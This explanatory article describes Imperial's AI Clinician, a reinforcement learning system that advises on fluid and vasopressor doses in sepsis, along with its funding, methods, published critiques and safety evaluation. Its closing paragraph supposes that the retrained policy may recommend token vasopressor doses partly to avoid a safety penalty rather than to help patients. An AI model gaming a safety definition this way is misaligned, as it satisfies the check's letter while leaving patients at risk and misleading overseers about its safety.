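# Aldo Faisal's UKRI Turing AI Fellowship: reinforcement learning to support doctors' treatment decisions

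## The fellowship and the problem it set out to solve

"Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare" is a research project at Imperial College London on software that advises hospital doctors about treatment. Aldo Faisal, Imperial's Professor of AI and Neuroscience, leads it under a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, announced the five-year award on 27 November 2020. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for the sequence of actions that produces the highest total reward. In a hospital, the actions are treatments and the reward depends on how well the patient does.

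The project builds on the AI Clinician, a system that Faisal and his colleagues published in 2018, two years before the award. The AI Clinician suggests doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. It is a form of clinical decision support, in which the software advises and a clinician makes the final decision.

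### What UKRI awarded

Faisal was one of fifteen researchers to receive an Acceleration Fellowship. The government put £20 million into the scheme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, ran it with the business department, the government's Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute. A further £2.3 million came from a fund for mathematical sciences, because some applications relied heavily on fundamental mathematics. Partners outside the universities had pledged more than £10 million in cash and in kind.

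The scheme was part of a £46 million initiative to keep and attract AI researchers. According to the government's page *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the Acceleration Fellowships were for mid-career researchers who might reach "a world-leading position" by the end of the five years. Their listed purposes include closer ties with industry and attention to safe and ethical AI at every stage of research. Delivering a finished product is not among them, which matters when judging the fellowship by whether hospitals now use its software.

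Faisal's staff page, Imperial College London's *Professor Aldo Faisal*, puts his award at £2 million including industry partners. That fits the totals for the scheme. An equal split of the public money would give each fellow about £1.5 million, and the partners' pledges would bring the average to a little over £2.1 million. Some trade coverage gave a figure ten times too high. The headline of Inavate's *AI doctor's assistant project awarded £20 million in funding* assigned the whole scheme to Faisal's project, although the first sentence of the article explains that fifteen projects share the money. (Faisal does direct a £20 million programme, UKRI's Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Healthcare, but that is a separate grant.)

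The fellowship's grant reference is EP/V025449/1. Neither UKRI's announcement nor the government's page gives start and end dates for Faisal's award. The government still listed him among the fellows in February 2025, and the World Health Summit's undated biography, *Aldo Faisal*, describes him as a current fellow. The biography must date from 2024 or later because it mentions his appointment to the German Ethics Council that year. Five years had passed since the announcement by November 2025, so as of December 2026 the award has probably ended, unless it started late or UKRI extended it.

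### The aims in 2020

UKRI's summary of the project described reinforcement learning as fundamentally different from the AI methods used in earlier decision support. The system, which UKRI compared to "an AI clinical colleague", would learn the best plan of action for a patient from existing hospital data and clinicians' expert knowledge. It would recommend interventions, such as starting a drug or changing a dose as the patient's needs changed. It would explain its advice in terms meaningful to the decision-makers and leave the decision to them.

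In Imperial's own, more expansive announcement, *Imperial engineer to develop AI clinician to help frontline health workers*, Dunning wrote that the software would monitor patients continuously, relieve pressure on the NHS, and distil the work of thousands of doctors treating millions of patients into a single system of best practice. That scale was an ambition, as the existing AI Clinician had learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients.

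The remaining aim was to apply the method outside medicine. UKRI named aerospace and energy as regulated sectors that need decision support and are short of highly skilled experts. Dunning reported "substantial industry support" for the fellowship from both sectors and from healthcare, and wrote that they were keen to find ways to deploy the technology. She named no company and described no planned system, so her article shows early interest but not whether either sector later used the method. The AI Clinician has remained a system for intensive care.

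### Why sepsis is the test case

Sepsis accounted for 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths worldwide in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths that year, according to *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) explains that patients receive antibiotics against the infection, and some also need a ventilator for the lungs, dialysis for the kidneys, and drugs to support the heart and circulation. Treatment of the circulation remains controversial after decades of research.

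During sepsis the blood vessels can widen and leak, so that blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little blood. Doctors have two main remedies. Intravenous fluid refills the circulation, and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, raise the pressure by narrowing the vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* sets out the traditional routine:

- Choose a target for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, usually above 65 millimetres of mercury.
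- Give fluid until it brings no further improvement, normally at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms.
- Start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock.

Patients whose blood pressure fluid alone cannot maintain have septic shock, and more than 40% of them die in hospital.

A single blood pressure target does not suit every patient, and clinicians still disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that both too little and too much treatment do harm. Untreated low blood pressure leads to organ failure and death. Too much fluid accumulates in the body and is itself a risk factor for organ failure, while too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

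Sepsis guidelines address patients in general. Anthony Gordon, an intensive care professor at Imperial and a senior author of the AI Clinician research, told The Engineer that clinicians still debated how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. The registry entry for one of the team's hospital studies, reproduced in MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, attributes part of the uncertainty to how much patients with sepsis differ. As a result, practice varies widely. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes sepsis dosing as having no clear optimal solution, "at least to the human eye".

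A learning program needs that variation between doctors. If every doctor gave the same dose to the same kind of patient, past records would hold no information about the alternatives. When doses differ, the program can compare what happened to similar patients after each one. But patients who look similar in the records may not have been, since doctors may have chosen a higher dose for reasons they didn't record.

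### States, actions, rewards and policies

All the work on the AI Clinician uses four terms from reinforcement learning, and a bedside example illustrates them. Suppose a 70-kilogram woman has pneumonia and sepsis, and her doctor reviews her treatment every four hours.

Her **state** is her measured condition at the moment of review: a mean arterial pressure of 58, very little urine, and two litres of fluid given so far. The **action** is what the doctor prescribes for the next four hours, for instance a slow drip and a low dose of noradrenaline. Four hours later she is in a new state, and the doctor chooses again. The **reward** is a number that scores the outcome. Festor and colleagues explain that in the original AI Clinician it was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if she had died. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in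 each state. The doctors' habits amount to a policy too, even if unwritten.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, the value of a policy from a given state is

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each successive action, E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that survival earns 100 points, death costs 100, nothing else scores, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A policy under which 80% of such patients survive then has a value of 80 − 20 = 60. One under which 70% survive has a value of 70 − 30 = 40, and the program should prefer the first.

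Because the score comes at the end, the method rates a dose by its effect on the patient's eventual outcome, not on the next monitor reading. A litre of fluid might raise this patient's blood pressure within the hour but still be the wrong choice if it leaves her overloaded with fluid three days later. Doctors also reason this way, but they can't keep thousands of earlier cases in mind as they do.

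A program can learn to play a game by trying moves and sometimes losing, but it can't be allowed to experiment with doses on patients. The AI Clinician therefore learned only from a fixed set of past records.

### Recommending is not diagnosing or predicting

Much of the better-known AI for sepsis detects the illness early and raises an alarm, rather than advising on treatment. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes two such systems with contrasting results. In a study of TREWS covering more than 590,000 patient encounters, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when the alert went unaddressed. When outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals had installed, it detected only a third of cases, and about one alert in eight was correct.

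Researchers can calculate such figures because they can check each detection against whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. They can also check forecasts against what happened later. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes an early study, by Celi and colleagues, of 3,014 intensive care patients on vasopressors. Their model used the first 24 hours of data to predict how much fluid a patient would need on the second day, and it was right 77.8% of the time.

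A recommended dose has no answer key to check it against. The chart shows what happened after the dose the doctor gave, but it doesn't show what would have happened after a different one. Nagendran and colleagues note that most medical studies of doctors using AI had looked at diagnosis, where researchers can calculate accuracy because there is an accepted right answer. They point out that the treatment of blood pressure in sepsis has no such answer. This is the central difficulty of the project, and it affects how the system learns, how anyone can test it, and how a doctor should judge its advice.

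### Who paid for what

The AI Clinician predates the fellowship, so not everything that carries the system's name should be credited to the fellowship. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial President's PhD fellowship supported the work's first author, the intensive care doctor Matthieu Komorowski. At that point, the team was already planning trials in UK hospitals and Faisal was talking of a commercial product.

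The safety work was part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York ran with money from the Lloyd's Register Foundation. The university's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists the 2022 study by Festor and colleagues among the project's papers. According to the study's funding statement, York and the foundation funded the work. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which pays for research in the NHS, contributed through three awards, one of them a professorship for Gordon. Festor's studentship came from the doctoral training centre that Faisal directs.

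That statement lists the fellowship as support for Faisal himself, who helped design the study and worked on the manuscript. This is a narrower contribution than paying for the study.

The NIHR and NHSX, which was then the NHS's digital technology unit, funded the hospital studies separately. The AI Clinician team also won a £300,000 interdisciplinary award from the Rosetrees charity in 2022. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a two-stage design in which researchers compare the software's advice with doctors' actual decisions before any doctor sees the advice.

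Faisal's most prominent later project is Nightingale AI, a not-for-profit effort to build a foundation model for health. This is a large general-purpose model, trained on patient records, biomedical data and medical literature, that others can adapt to particular tasks. The World Health Summit biography mentions both Nightingale AI and the fellowship but does not connect them. Imperial College London's *PhD Researchers Inspire at Public Engagement Showcase*, a page of posts from Faisal's training centres, does not connect them either. The page also describes a children's version of the AI Clinician, which Imperial is developing with the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California. The partners have pooled 36,000 anonymised records from the hospital with 20,000 from the NHS.

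## Learning better doses from past treatment records

The AI Clinician is essentially a table with 750 rows. Each row pairs a type of patient condition with the doses of fluid and vasopressor that have the best estimated outcome. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the table from 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012.

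### From patient records to a policy

The researchers took up to 72 hours of data on each patient, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided it into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs given. The researchers excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer choosing doses to keep the patient alive.

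K-means clustering then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group is a state. Death and discharge are two further states, where a record ends.

The researchers divided each treatment into five levels, one for no dose and four for bands of increasing dose. The top band for fluid was more than 530 millilitres in four hours. Combining the five fluid levels with the five vasopressor levels gave 25 possible actions.

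The team used 80% of the admissions for training. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state in the next block, and they dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times. The reward was 100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. The value of a state s under a policy is then

V(s) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is the dose that the policy prescribes in state s, and s′ is a possible next state. T is the share of past cases in which that dose led from s to s′, and R is the reward for reaching s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The team set γ, the discount factor for later rewards, at 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one.

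The researchers used policy iteration to find the best policy. The program starts with random doses, calculates the value of every state, switches each state to the dose with the highest value, and repeats the last two steps until no switch improves the policy.

The following example of one such switch uses invented numbers. Suppose 90% of patients in a "recovering" state survive and 10% die in the next block, so the state is worth 90 − 10 = 80. In a "deteriorating" state, 55% survive and 45% die, so it is worth 10. A patient with low blood pressure can receive either more fluid or a low dose of vasopressor. Among past patients, 60% were recovering and 40% deteriorating after more fluid, compared with 80% and 20% after the vasopressor.

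- Fluid: 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10) = 51.5
- Vasopressor: 0.99 × (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10) = 65.3

The program picks the vasopressor on the assumption that the drug caused the better split of outcomes. If doctors had mostly given the vasopressor to patients who were likely to recover anyway, the calculation would be the same, but the choice could be wrong.

### The test on other hospitals

The team built 500 versions of the model from different random samples of the Boston data. They kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value in the remaining 20% of admissions. They tested it on a separate American database from Philips, using 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals. This database didn't record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead.

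On the scale from −100 to 100, the AI's policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The AI's policy used less fluid on average and more vasopressor. Patients in the database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI's policy.

The researchers also compared the doses doctors gave with those the AI would have suggested. The two were close 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% of the time for fluid. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's suggestions, and it rose as doses got further above or below them.

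### Estimating the value of doses nobody gave

No patient in either database was treated by the AI, so the figure of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation. The technique gives each patient's record a weight that depends on how closely the doctors' choices resembled the AI's:

w = product over all blocks of (probability that the AI chooses the dose given ÷ probability that doctors choose it)

The estimated value of the AI's policy is a weighted average of the patients' discounted rewards, Σ wG ÷ Σ w, where G is a patient's discounted reward and w is that patient's weight. If doctors gave a certain dose to half the patients in a state and the AI would always give it, those patients count double to stand in for the other half, who were treated differently.

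Multiplying over many blocks causes the problem. With 25 actions, there are 15,625 possible treatment sequences after only three blocks, almost as many as there were patients in the Boston data. A typical record has 14 blocks, so very few patients received the AI's doses throughout. Requiring an exact match would have excluded almost everyone, so the researchers assumed that the AI's policy takes its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

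The average can then depend on a few patients. In an invented group of 100 patients, one has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. That one patient accounts for about half of the total weight, so whether he lived or died moves the result by about 100 points, far more than the 28-point gap between the AI and the doctors.

### The argument that the AI would save lives

The case for benefit needs three premises:

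1. The records hold the information that drove doctors' choices.
2. The 750 states capture a patient's condition well enough for patients in the same state to be comparable.
3. Off-policy evaluation gives a reliable estimate of what would happen under the AI's doses.

If all three premises hold, following the AI's advice would save lives. The 2018 paper concluded only that the model "could improve patient outcomes" and called for clinical trials. Four researchers in Atlanta, three of them at Emory University, still thought its claims went too far. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged all three premises. The original team replied within weeks in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

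Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, so a program can mistake the treatment for the cause of death. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician had made this mistake and learned to avoid treating very ill patients. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues later found a similar bias against aggressive treatment in policies they had trained themselves (*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, 2021).

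The team replied that the AI recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, which a program that simply avoided treatment would not do. This is a good answer for vasopressors but doesn't settle the matter for fluid, where the AI does recommend less than doctors give. On fluid, the team cited a small randomised trial whose results leaned towards restricting it. That gives some independent support for recommending less fluid, but not for the particular doses.

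The same problem affects the finding about matching doses. Jeter and colleagues noted that a patient who received 800 millilitres more than the AI advised may have been sicker to begin with. Another weakness, disclosed in the reply, is that the comparison averaged each patient's gaps over time, so someone who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

The team's main safeguard was to limit the AI to actions that doctors often took, which keeps it away from doses that nobody has tried. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions agreed with the AI's preferred action. But an average state contains roughly 260 blocks of training data, so 5% is only about 13 cases, and in the other 237 states the share was 5% or less. A dose that few doctors chose may also have gone to unusual patients, for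 whom missing information does the most damage.

Each state averages a patient's blood pressure over a four-hour block, but pressure can collapse and recover within that time. If a doctor restores it with a vasopressor, the block may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose, and the program could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Jeter and colleagues also objected that states don't record trends, so a patient who is improving can be in the same state as one who is getting worse.

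The team conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise with the available data. To defend the model, they simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in reality, and the average record length was also nearly right. The model can evidently reproduce the overall results of the doctors' habits, but that is an easier test than predicting what happens to a particular patient when those habits change.

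The critics also wanted rewards for short-term goals such as an adequate blood pressure. The argument against this in the reply is stronger, because earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improve such readings have sometimes worsened long-term survival.

**Reliability of the evaluation.** The critics pointed to a chart in the original paper in which a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. The team explained that the weighting discards patients who received any drug, so the evaluation of this policy covers only the healthiest patients. They added that the AI's policy is very different from giving no drugs.

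The explanation is correct, but it confirms that a policy can score highly because of which patients the method counts. The AI's score may be high for the same reason. Rewards lose 1% of their value per block, so if every patient survived a typical record of 14 blocks, the score would be about 87. By this rough calculation, a score of 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% of patients would die. In the Philips data, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, and it is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could have saved nearly all of them.

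Other parts of the critique are weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. But their version used one-hour time blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Faisal's team fairly objected that one patient's results from a different model are little evidence about their own.

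The two sides disagreed less about the conclusion than their tone suggests. The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and accepted that it might have learned some wrong decisions. A trial was still needed, and the 2018 results were a reason to run one.

*How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) raises a different doubt about the data. The researchers trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how severe a patient's sepsis would be 6 to 18 hours later. Including the doses patients received barely improved the predictions. Doctors' doses did vary, as the method requires, but the variation seemed to make little measurable difference, which leaves a program little to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that better models might find an effect, and they measured severity over hours rather than survival at 90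 days.

### Stating how uncertain the advice is

After the exchange, Faisal's group retrained the AI Clinician with safety constraints and worked on measuring how far to trust each recommendation. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. If 5,000 similar patients received a dose and half of them died, the next patient has about an even chance of survival, and more records won't make the outcome easier to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If only six similar patients received a dose and all survived, the result looks excellent, but six cases are weak evidence that the dose is good.

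The method estimates the whole range of possible outcomes for each dose, whereas the original system estimated only an average. It describes the range using quantiles, such as the score that a tenth of patients fall below. It also uses many versions of the model that are plausible given the data.

- Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each quantile across the versions, averaged over the quantiles. It is high when the versions disagree.
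- Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance between the quantiles after averaging over the versions. It is high when the versions agree that outcomes differ widely.

The researchers first tested the method on toy problems where they knew the right answer. In a grid without randomness, they removed nearly all the data about the central square, and epistemic uncertainty was high there. In another grid, wind blew the program towards a cliff 20% of the time, and aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the wind could do the most harm. They then applied the method to the sepsis model, which has 752 states and 25 actions. Epistemic uncertainty was high only in states that patients rarely reached.

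A doctor could use such a signal to give less weight to advice based on a few cases, but it would not reveal missing information. If thousands of records all lack the same important fact, the versions of the model will give similar results and the uncertainty will look low. The paper was a proof of concept with only a sketch of a screen for doctors, so it didn't test whether the warnings identify bad advice.

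The paper's acknowledgements list the fellowship as support for Faisal, alongside a doctoral studentship for Festor and an NIHR award for the project. The fellowship also supported Faisal's work on *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024), which covers models with a finite number of states, like the AI Clinician's. It uses uncertainty to choose a policy as well as to describe it, by looking for the policy with the best average value across all the models that are plausible given the data.

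### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Research by other groups has since put numbers on the weakness of off-policy evaluation. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, using blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. They reported the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients who contribute to a weighted average:

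ESS = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

The effective sample size for the invented group of 100 patients above is about 4. In the standard four-hour setting, Sun and Tang's test set of roughly 2,750 stays had an effective sample size of 162. Their policy scored 94.9 on a scale where survival earns 100 and death earns 0, with a confidence interval from 92.5 to 96.7. The doctors' score of 94.1 falls within that interval, so the test did not show which was better. During model selection, policies scored close to 100 when the effective sample was small, and their scores fell as it grew, as expected if the most impressive results come from the fewest patients.

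The study gives the critics of four-hour blocks only limited support. Policies with blocks of one or two hours performed best overall, but on four-hour data they scored almost the same as the four-hour policy.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) tested the premise about missing information. If the records contain what drove doctors' choices, and a model of those choices is correct, then weighting should make patients who received different doses look alike in their other measurements. In the usual sepsis set-up, with 25 actions and up to 18 blocks, weighting made patients in the test data more alike only for the first two blocks (eight hours). With fluid alone, which has five actions, the improvement lasted for four blocks.

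Spear and colleagues conclude that either such studies carry a high risk of bias or the existing checks are too noisy to judge them. They used continuous measurements instead of the 750 states, so their result applies more directly to the AI Clinician's successors than to the 2018 model. They also found that two common ways of steadying the weights can give false reassurance. Over long periods, these corrections make the weights nearly equal, so the weighting has almost no effect and the check shows no deterioration.

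Newer algorithms still depend on the same kind of evidence. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) applies a recent learning method to the MIMIC-III patients and the same 25 actions. The study could not test its policy on live patients, so one of its measures was how often the policy matched the doctors' decisions. A close match may be reassuring about safety, but it can't show that the policy is better than the doctors.

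Asking a narrower question is more promising. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving noradrenaline. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier, and when patients were on lower doses of noradrenaline. When doctors' treatment agreed with the model, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for differences between patients.

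One decision about one drug leaves far fewer possible treatment sequences than 25 actions repeated over three days, and using more hospitals makes the result less dependent on local habits. But the study was again retrospective, comparing patients whose doctors happened to agree with a model with patients whose doctors did not. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do, although the article's headline makes a causal claim.

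## Safety: defining dangerous doses and testing in hospitals

A treatment system is safe, as the term is used here, if it avoids foreseeable harm to patients from bad advice. This is separate from whether its advice improves survival on average. Suppose a system would save every patient except one in 500, to whom it recommends a fatal overdose. Those deaths would lower its score by 0.4 points on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to 100, far too little for off-policy evaluation to detect. To find such failures, researchers have to define dangerous doses in advance and then search for them.

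The 2018 research on the AI Clinician focused on average effectiveness. In 2022, Festor and colleagues acknowledged that the team had done little to assess safety, and set out to do so with a method from safety engineering.

### From hazards to evidence

The method is called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For example, the same cancer-screening software needs stricter requirements in a setting where no independent clinician checks its output.

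AMLAS has six stages, and developers return to earlier ones when a later one exposes a problem:

1. Identify how the software could contribute to harm, and state what it must do to avoid that.
2. Turn those statements into requirements that someone can measure.
3. Collect suitable data, with separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Train the model and record the design choices.
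5. Verify the model against the requirements, using the data set aside for the purpose.
6. Install the model in the wider system and test it there.

One hazard in sepsis is organ failure from untreated low blood pressure. A measurable requirement might be that the software recommends either a vasopressor or more than a very small amount of fluid whenever mean arterial pressure is below 55 millimetres of mercury. Evaluators can then test this by counting how often the software fails to do so.

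Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers and a requirement can be a maximum error rate. Sepsis dosing has no known answers, so Festor and colleagues instead specified doses that are clearly wrong. Experts can often agree on those even when they can't agree on the best dose.

### Four dangerous scenarios

According to the University of York, its researcher Yan Jia identified the basic hazard, which was that the AI Clinician had no fixed rules to stop it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. The team's clinicians then chose situations in which a patient would receive far too little or far too much of either treatment. York's project page mentions five scenarios, but the published study has four.

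| | Patient's condition | Dangerous dose | Times the condition occurred | Times doctors gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 micrograms per kilogram a minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
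| D | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid (over 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

All pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is measured in the large veins near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is. A patient in scenario C probably needs fluid but gets none, while a patient in scenario D already has too much and gets more.

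The researchers compared the doctors' doses with those the AI would have recommended at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III. By these definitions, doctors made an unsafe choice 21,489 times (2.18%) and the original AI Clinician 20,079 times (2.04%). The AI did better in scenarios A, B and D, and there was no statistically significant difference in scenario C.

The four rows of the table add up to 22,489 unsafe choices by doctors, exactly 1,000 more than the total Festor and colleagues give. This may be because some decisions fall under two scenarios, but such a round difference could also be a misprint. If the higher figure is right, the AI made about 11% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors, rather than 7% fewer.

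To check whether each difference could be due to chance, the team calculated

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p)/N)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of unsafe choices by the AI and the doctors, p is the average of the two, and N is the number of times the condition occurred. A result beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. In scenario C, where N is only 661, the two shares would have to differ by more than five percentage points to pass. The lack of a significant difference there is therefore weak evidence that the AI and the doctors were equally safe. In the other scenarios the formula probably overstates the certainty, because it treats every decision as independent when many came from the same patients.

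This pattern arises partly because the AI generally gives less fluid than doctors do, which helps patients who are overloaded with fluid but not those who need more.

### A penalty for dangerous doses

The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a new reward. It still depended on whether the patient survived, but every decision that met the definition of a dangerous scenario now cost 30 points. The researchers arrived at 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the AI's policy. They used Q-learning, which keeps a score Q for each dose in each state and adjusts it after every recorded decision:

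Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s, a, s′ and γ mean the same as in the original model, and r is the immediate reward. The term with "max" is the score of the best dose available in the next state, and α sets how far each record moves the score. A penalty makes r negative, so the score of a dangerous dose falls each time it appears in the records.

An invented example shows the effect of a 30-point penalty if survival still scores 100 and death scores −100. Suppose patients with very low blood pressure seem to survive 80% of the time without treatment and 75% of the time with a low dose of vasopressor. No treatment is then worth 60 points and the low dose 50, so the original program recommends no treatment. The penalty reduces the value of no treatment to 30, and the program switches to the vasopressor. But if 95% of untreated patients seemed to survive, no treatment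 would be worth 60 even after the penalty, and the program would still recommend it. The penalty can outweigh an apparent survival advantage of up to 15 percentage points, so it discourages dangerous doses without forbidding them.

The retrained AI made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original AI. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which the researchers think may be a response to untreated low blood pressure.

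That improvement is modest for doses that the team called "unquestionably dangerous" in its own account for York, and most of the unsafe recommendations remained. A fixed rule that blocked such doses could have removed all of them and would have addressed Jia's original concern more directly. It is reasonable to object that some patients are exceptions to such a rule, but if there are many, the scenarios are less clearly dangerous than the team suggested.

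Festor and colleagues also reported that retraining did not significantly compromise performance. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The first two figures are based on different reward functions, because only the retrained policy loses points for dangerous doses. If survival were identical under both policies, one penalty for roughly every three patients would account for the whole gap.

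Penalties can only lower a score, so on survival alone the retrained policy must be worth at least 90, which is at most 9.5 points less than the original. On a scale from −100 to 100, that is a loss of at most about five percentage points in survival. This limit holds only if the estimates are sound, and they look doubtful. A value of 0 for the doctors would mean that about half their patients died, whereas the real figure in the 2018 research was 22.5%, and a value of 99.5 for the original policy would mean that almost nobody dies.

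### Objections to the test

Intensive care doctors in Boston left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the scenario A cases, which amounted to thousands of times. To examine whether this was a repeated serious mistake or many of the doctors had a reason, Festor and colleagues trained separate models to predict when doctors would make an unsafe choice, and looked at which measurements mattered most to the predictions. In scenario A, doctors were more likely to withhold treatment from patients with less organ failure, low lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

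If so, some of the choices that count as unsafe were sensible, and an AI that avoids them isn't necessarily safer. The analysis reflected less well on doctors in scenario B, where sicker patients were more likely to receive the maximum dose despite high blood pressure. The researchers suspect that staff had sometimes failed to reduce a dose that the patient no longer needed. However, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after some brain injuries or bleeds.

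Dying patients are another complication. The team tried to exclude anyone whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but accepts that some remained in the data. Their untreated low blood pressure would inflate the count of unsafe choices and mislead the program during training. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that current AI models still cannot tell reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying. However, untreated patients in scenario A tended to be less sick, which suggests that dying patients were not the main reason for the high figure.

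A more basic weakness is that the researchers tested the AI by counting the same four kinds of decision they had penalised, and did so in the training data. A fall in the count shows that the penalty worked as intended, but can't show that the AI avoids other dangers, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure, which the team names as a hazard for future versions. It also doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to new patients, which is why AMLAS calls for separate verification data.

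The program could also meet the definition without helping the patient. A decision no longer counts as scenario A if it includes any vasopressor, even a dose too small to restore the blood pressure. The retrained AI's tendency to recommend low doses may be good medicine, or it may partly be a way of avoiding the penalty. The count of dangerous decisions would be the same either way.

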